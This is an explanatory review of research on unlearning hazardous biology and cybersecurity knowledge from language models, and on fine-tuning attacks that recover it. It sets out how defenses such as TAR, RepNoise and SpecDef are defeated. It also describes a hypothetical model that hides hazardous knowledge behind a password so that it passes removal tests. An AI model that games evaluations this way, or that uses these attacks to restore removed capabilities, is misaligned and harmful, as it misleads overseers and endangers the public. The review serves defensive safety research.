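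### Why passing would not prove removal

In principle, Deeb and Roger want the unlearning method that leaves the strongest possible attacker with the lowest accuracy on V. RTT is only one attack, and training on T might not reveal V if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. A method that blocked fine-tuning could also produce a low score without removing anything, although RTT worked against RepNoise, the one such method they tried.

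A malicious or careless developer could combine the two problems in a model that gives hazardous facts only after a password and also resists further training. An attacker without the password would recover nothing with RTT, so the model would pass the test with all its hazardous knowledge intact.

Inspecting the weights directly would avoid this difficulty, but researchers can fully do this only in very small networks. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognize logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". The weights of these networks show which clauses they have learned. The researchers erased a clause in three ways, then fine-tuned the network for up to 60 passes through the data. The table shows how often the network relearned to detect the erased clause.

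| Erasure method | Fine-tuned on the erased clause | Fine-tuned on all clauses | Fine-tuned on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Task vector | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Distillation | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The task vector method trains a copy of the network to know the clause better, then subtracts that change from the original weights. Both this method and gradient ascent left the weights for the erased clause pointing in almost exactly the same direction as before. When fine-tuning on other clauses changed the weights, it moved them in almost the opposite direction from erasure. This helps explain how training on some facts can bring back others.

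But in 54% of the gradient ascent runs, fine-tuning on other clauses failed to restore an erased clause that was still plainly visible in the weights. This attack was weaker than RTT because it used clauses that had never been erased. The result still shows how a failed recovery can be mistaken for removal.

Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on data that leave out the erased clause. The student's weights were almost unrelated to the original's, and it recovered the clause only after training on that clause alone. Unrelated weights aren't enough to show that the clause was removed, because a new network can store it in a different place. But together with the failed recoveries, they make distillation the most promising of the three methods.

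Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) took a partial step in this direction for language models in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They translated parts of the weights into the words they promote, and found hundreds of "concept vectors", each encoding a particular concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. Deleting the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attack. This is evidence for the interpretability-based approach Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, but checking known vectors cannot rule out copies of the knowledge elsewhere in the weights.

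### Facts and capabilities

RTT also depends on finding enough independent facts, which is difficult in a subject where the facts are closely connected. To make WMDP suitable, Deeb and Roger cut its biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785. Their filter was so aggressive that most of the questions it discarded did not overlap. It also removed questions that tested a skill, such as working out which inputs make a piece of code return a given number.

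Deeb and Roger accept that their test does not cover capabilities such as coding. A model that can answer one coding question can probably answer the next, so no split into T and V would keep the two sets independent. This is a serious gap for a funder worried about bioweapons, since an attacker needs help with planning and troubleshooting as well as isolated facts.

Roger has argued that the gap is narrower than it looks, because many skills rest on information that a developer could remove. For instance, nobody can write Python without knowing its syntax. But he accepts that a model with enough time to think could probably rediscover some kinds of information.

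Barez and colleagues are more pessimistic. They distinguish knowledge, which is often fairly localized, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge across fields. A model that has unlearned a security exploit might rebuild it from basic programming concepts. One that has unlearned a method of making a dangerous chemical might work out how to make it from different materials. These are arguments rather than experimental results, but they become more persuasive as models get better at reasoning.

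Removing the underlying concepts as well would damage legitimate work, because much of this knowledge is dual-use, with both beneficial and harmful applications. Barez and colleagues add that removing them could make a model less safe. For example, a coding assistant that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to notice them in the software it writes.

So passing RTT would not be sufficient for safety, and it may not be necessary either. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making information hard enough to access could suffice. They prefer removal because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist attack. They ask anyone who proposes a method to state whether it aims to remove information or to make it harder to access.

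## Resisting relearning, or never learning: methods and results since the call

Since the call, researchers have used "robust" both for methods that remove information and for methods that make it slow to relearn. The data used to retrain the model largely determines which of these an experiment can detect. If testers fine-tune the model on the forgotten material, it can learn that material from scratch, so the result mainly shows how long relearning takes. Training only on other facts or unrelated text, as in RTT, tests whether the knowledge remained after unlearning.

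### Making relearning slow

Tampering attack resistance (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues, is the method that Open Philanthropy's call named. According to *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, TAR starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the starting weights to make the attacker's version as uncertain as possible about the forgotten material. A further loss keeps the model's activations close to their earlier values to protect its other abilities.

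Siddiqui and colleagues tested TAR on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten images. They applied it to models already unlearned by other methods, then measured accuracy on forgotten images that the attacker had not trained on. TAR did not make the models more resistant to relearning. In the same study, fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised accuracy on unusual forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods. A model retrained without those images stayed at 50%, so the information had survived unlearning.

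*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison of language models, citing earlier tests in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

RepNoise combines unlearning with noise in the model's internal representations of hazardous text, which should leave less for fine-tuning to build on. Deeb and Roger still recovered information from a RepNoise model with RTT, training only on other facts. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained on the forgotten material itself and found that RepNoise's protection weakened markedly as the attack lengthened from 40 steps to 500.

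Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights in a flat region, where small changes to them barely affect the model's outputs, so the first steps of fine-tuning should achieve little. Sijia Liu, very likely a recipient of Open Philanthropy's invariance grant, co-authored the paper that applied SAM to relearning attacks. That paper came out before the grant. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran RTT on models trained with SAM and found inconsistent gains, often with a loss of general ability.

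Invariance-based unlearning, the subject of that grant, adds an objective meant to preserve the forgetting when someone later fine-tunes the model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) group an existing invariance method with TAR and SAM and object that all three leave the suppressed knowledge in weights the model keeps.

The other funded group, at Carnegie Mellon, has worked on evaluation. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) published BLUR, a benchmark with relearning texts at three levels of relevance. For WMDP, the middle level is general college biology and the lowest is Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. None of the texts contains the answers, so BLUR tests for knowledge that survived unlearning. Existing methods did much worse on it than on the original benchmarks, and simple ones such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones. The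 grant may not have funded this paper.

### How much the learning rate matters

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and an attacker can choose any value. In February 2026, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* compared ten defenses across a range of learning rates. The table shows how many steps an attacker needed to raise a model's WMDP biology score above 60%, or the final score if the attack had not succeeded after 510 steps.

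| Defense | Score before attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 48.2% | 93 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 30 steps | 23 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 30 steps | 33 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 40 steps | 46 steps |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% | 43 steps | 63 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 66 steps | 66 steps |
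| Filtered training data (a different model) | 40.8% | – | 47.6% | 126 steps |

TAR appears to resist relearning almost completely at the lowest learning rate, but 66 steps at a higher rate defeated it. A tester who tried only the lowest rate would have reported a success. None of the well-known methods prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough rates. Adding SAM to plain NPO increased the number of steps needed for relearning by between 3 and 17 at the two higher rates in the table.

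These figures measure how quickly the models learned, not how much knowledge had been removed. The 60% target is well above the undefended model's starting score of 48.2%, so the models must have learned something new during the attack, whether facts about biology or how to answer this kind of question.

The same paper proposed a defense, SpecDef, which greatly enlarges a few of the values that determine how strongly a layer responds to its input. An extra layer cancels the effect, so the model's answers stay the same, but ordinary fine-tuning steps become so disruptive that the model breaks down. The paper also proved that an attacker who understands the method can get around any defense of this kind by splitting the altered layers into several gentler ones and then training normally. The resources this takes grow in proportion to the size of the model.

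### Immunization

Immunization means preparing a model before release so that later fine-tuning toward a harmful goal makes slow progress. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called BECON, which flattens the loss on the harmful task around the released weights, so that a training step reduces that loss very little. BECON also gives the loss high curvature in some directions and almost none in others, which makes an efficient learning rate harder to find.

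They added BECON to NPO on Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned on samples from the WMDP biology forget set itself. After 60 samples, accuracy had risen to 63% with plain NPO but only 36% with NPO and BECON, compared with 25% for random guessing. They report these results as unlearning effectiveness, which is one minus accuracy, giving 0.37 for plain NPO and 0.64 with BECON.

The model unlearned with plain NPO recovered from so few samples that the knowledge seems to have survived. BECON adds terms to the same objective, but they are designed to obstruct training rather than erase knowledge, so its better score is evidence of slower relearning.

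Nguyen and colleagues ran harder tests on a related problem, fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests. At low learning rates, a moderation model flagged about 1% of the BECON model's answers as harmful. At the highest learning rate, it flagged 55%, about the same as for TAR and RepNoise. They concluded that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

### Minor components

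The strongest RTT result on knowledge from pretraining comes from a different idea. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along many others, called minor components. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. With some simplifying assumptions, they derived how much of the change along component k an attacker undoes in T training steps:

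Recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

Here σₖ² is the amount of variation along the component, and c is a positive constant. If one component has a hundredth of the variation of another, the attacker needs a hundred times as many steps to reverse the change along it.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor components. It can be added to other methods, such as MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers as unlike the original outputs as possible, and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant directions from each weight update.

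Xiao and colleagues ran RTT on Llama-3.1-8B, so the attacker trained only on other facts. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1 → 57.5 | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
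| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The full combination kept the attacker's accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the model's MMLU score fell by only about one point. This is a far better result than any Deeb and Roger found for pretrained knowledge in 2024. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU achieved little without it. The biology result also depends on how many dominant components the developer removes. When two were removed instead of eight, the attacker reached 36.7%, a worse result for the developer than using CIR alone.

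Xiao and colleagues did not report the original model's score after the same RTT, so nobody can calculate a recovery rate from their results. Their theory also predicts that changes to minor components are slow to reverse, which does not mean the information is gone. Deeb and Roger had warned that a method could score well on RTT by obstructing fine-tuning. Until somebody tries longer and more varied attacks, the result is promising but not conclusive evidence of removal.

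### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

Filtering pretraining data avoids having to erase knowledge because the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms drawn from the WMDP biology forget set, about 8% of the total. The strictest version dropped all of these, while another used a small classifier to decide which to keep in the final phase of training.

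Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology. But it only works if done before a model is trained, so fixing an existing model means repeating pretraining.

To test the filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted relearning throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores either, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. The Wikipedia test is better evidence that the filtered models had nothing to recover, because the text could not have taught them the answers.

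The February comparison looks less favorable, since a 126-step attack raised a filtered model's score to 61.8%. But O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%, so the attack raised the filtered model's score above that of its unfiltered counterpart. Some of the gain may have come from test-taking shortcuts, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They removed guessable questions from their own tests.

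The researchers acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. They expect good training material to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, given how much the WMDP datasets cost to build.

Filtering cannot stop a model from using hazardous text in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text much as RMU does, prevented this. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

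This weakness matters more if the attacker needs a tutor to explain the passage than if they could simply read it. The weakness can even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give vetted researchers a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

Filtering serves the purpose of Open Philanthropy's definition better than any method that alters a trained model, because it aims to produce the model the funder uses for comparison, one that has never seen the subject. The test on the forget set was also harsher than the funder's criterion, because it gave the attacker the information. But the call asked for unlearning, and filtering doesn't alter a trained model. Filtering also satisfies the definition only to the extent that the filter is complete, since a model can learn from documents the filter missed or infer facts from those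 it kept.

### Distilling into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues used distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, to show why acting as if it has forgotten something is weak evidence that a model has. They trained a small model that knew English and Korean to match an "oracle" that had never seen Korean. The model's outputs became almost identical to the oracle's, yet it relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A student with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

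The tester trained on Korean text in every case, which normally measures only how fast a model relearns. The oracle makes this more informative because it never knew the subject. If another model relearns no faster than the oracle, its weights probably contain little that helps it relearn.

The random student worked nearly as well when its teacher was an ordinary unlearned model, at least when the unlearning had gone well. Starting from random weights is expensive, however, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

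θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Damaging the model more made the unlearning more robust, but the model then took more compute to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

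The WMDP results were weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods made a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attributed this to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining used. A company that already distills its models to make them cheaper to run could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost. But the student copies whatever the teacher still shows, so distillation cannot fix poor unlearning, and like filtering, it gives no obvious protection against hazardous text in the prompt.

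Siddiqui and colleagues found a related pattern in their image classifiers, which resisted relearning better the further their weights had moved from the original during unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou found the reverse in language models, but they measured the change differently.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A developer can also let the model learn hazardous material but control where it is stored. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to choose which weights each piece of training data can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined this method into Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM).

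The developer reserves some weights in every layer for the unwanted subject. Training on text labeled as hazardous changes only the reserved weights. During training on text labeled as safe, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network has to work without them. Unlabeled text can change any weight. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

SGTM tolerates labeling errors better than filtering does. When a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model can learn from it. With SGTM, the reserved weights already handle the document's subject, so training on a missed document mostly changes those weights.

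Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology. They then fine-tuned it on biology text until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model. Relearning took 92 million tokens, the same as for a model trained with strict filtering, compared with 13 million for RMU. SGTM needed about 6% more computing than normal training to reach the same general ability. The model was tiny by current standards, and a developer has to adopt the method before pretraining begins.

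Jin and colleagues' method, REX, applies the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. REX adds new experts, trains them on hazardous text while the original experts train only on general text, and then deletes the new ones. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than three points. The developer can keep the version with the added experts for authorized users.

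After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, the REX model's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while an RMU model's rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the REX procedure restores the hazardous experts for this training and deletes them again afterward, which an attacker who downloads the public model would not do. The result supports REX as a way for developers to continue training their own models, but is much weaker evidence that a stolen or open copy would resist relearning. REX also applies RMU lightly to deal with hazardous knowledge left in the original experts, so part of its effect may be suppression.

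### Progress on the call's projects

TAR has had the most scrutiny of the four published methods that Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to test, and it has done poorly. It is the only one of the four in the February 2026 comparison.

The method of Georgiev and colleagues tries to match the outputs of a simulated oracle. In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, a model that matched a real oracle almost perfectly still relearned rapidly, so an approximation applied to the same weights is unlikely to do better. The experiment did not test Georgiev and colleagues' method, however, and it leaves open how the methods of Christ and Guo would perform.

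The interpretability project has advanced further, if MCU counts as part of it. MCU uses the structure of a model's activations and scores well on RTT, in line with the call's goals. But it does not identify where a particular fact is stored, so it is only loosely an interpretability method. Hong and colleagues' work on concept vectors is closer to the original idea.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed research up to mid-2026, focusing on methods that adjust a trained model's weights. They concluded that none of the three families of methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

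AI companies appear to have adopted data filtering before unlearning. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that filter pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as an example. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the companies had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked, so outsiders cannot judge how much hazardous knowledge the resulting models still have.
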